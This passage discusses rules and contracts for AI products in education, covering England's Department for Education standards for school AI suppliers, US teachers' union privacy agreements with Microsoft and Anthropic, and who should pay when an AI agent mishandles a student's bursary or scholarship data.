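The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, sets standards for products used by schools and colleges in England. Suppliers should test new versions before release, let administrators give users different permissions, assess risks and run a formal complaints process. The supplier that deals with the school is responsible for making sure that companies further up the supply chain meet the standards. The standards are guidance, not law, and don't address universities. Their requirement to log activity applies only to products that learners use, so a college that wants logs from a back-office agent handling bursaries has to ask for them in the contract.

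A single college may have little power to negotiate with AI companies, but American teachers' unions have tried to agree terms on a larger scale. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reports that Microsoft accepted a national union's rules for data contracts in September, and Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reports a similar agreement in November. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, hopes that such safeguards will eventually become law. Both agreements concern privacy, however, and do not determine who pays when an agent misreads Leila's data.

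Sellers will resist unlimited liability, and reasonably so, because an inexpensive product could cancel hundreds of scholarships in one afternoon. Capping what the seller pays may be a fair compromise. The university should then cover the rest, since it, not Leila, chose the agent.
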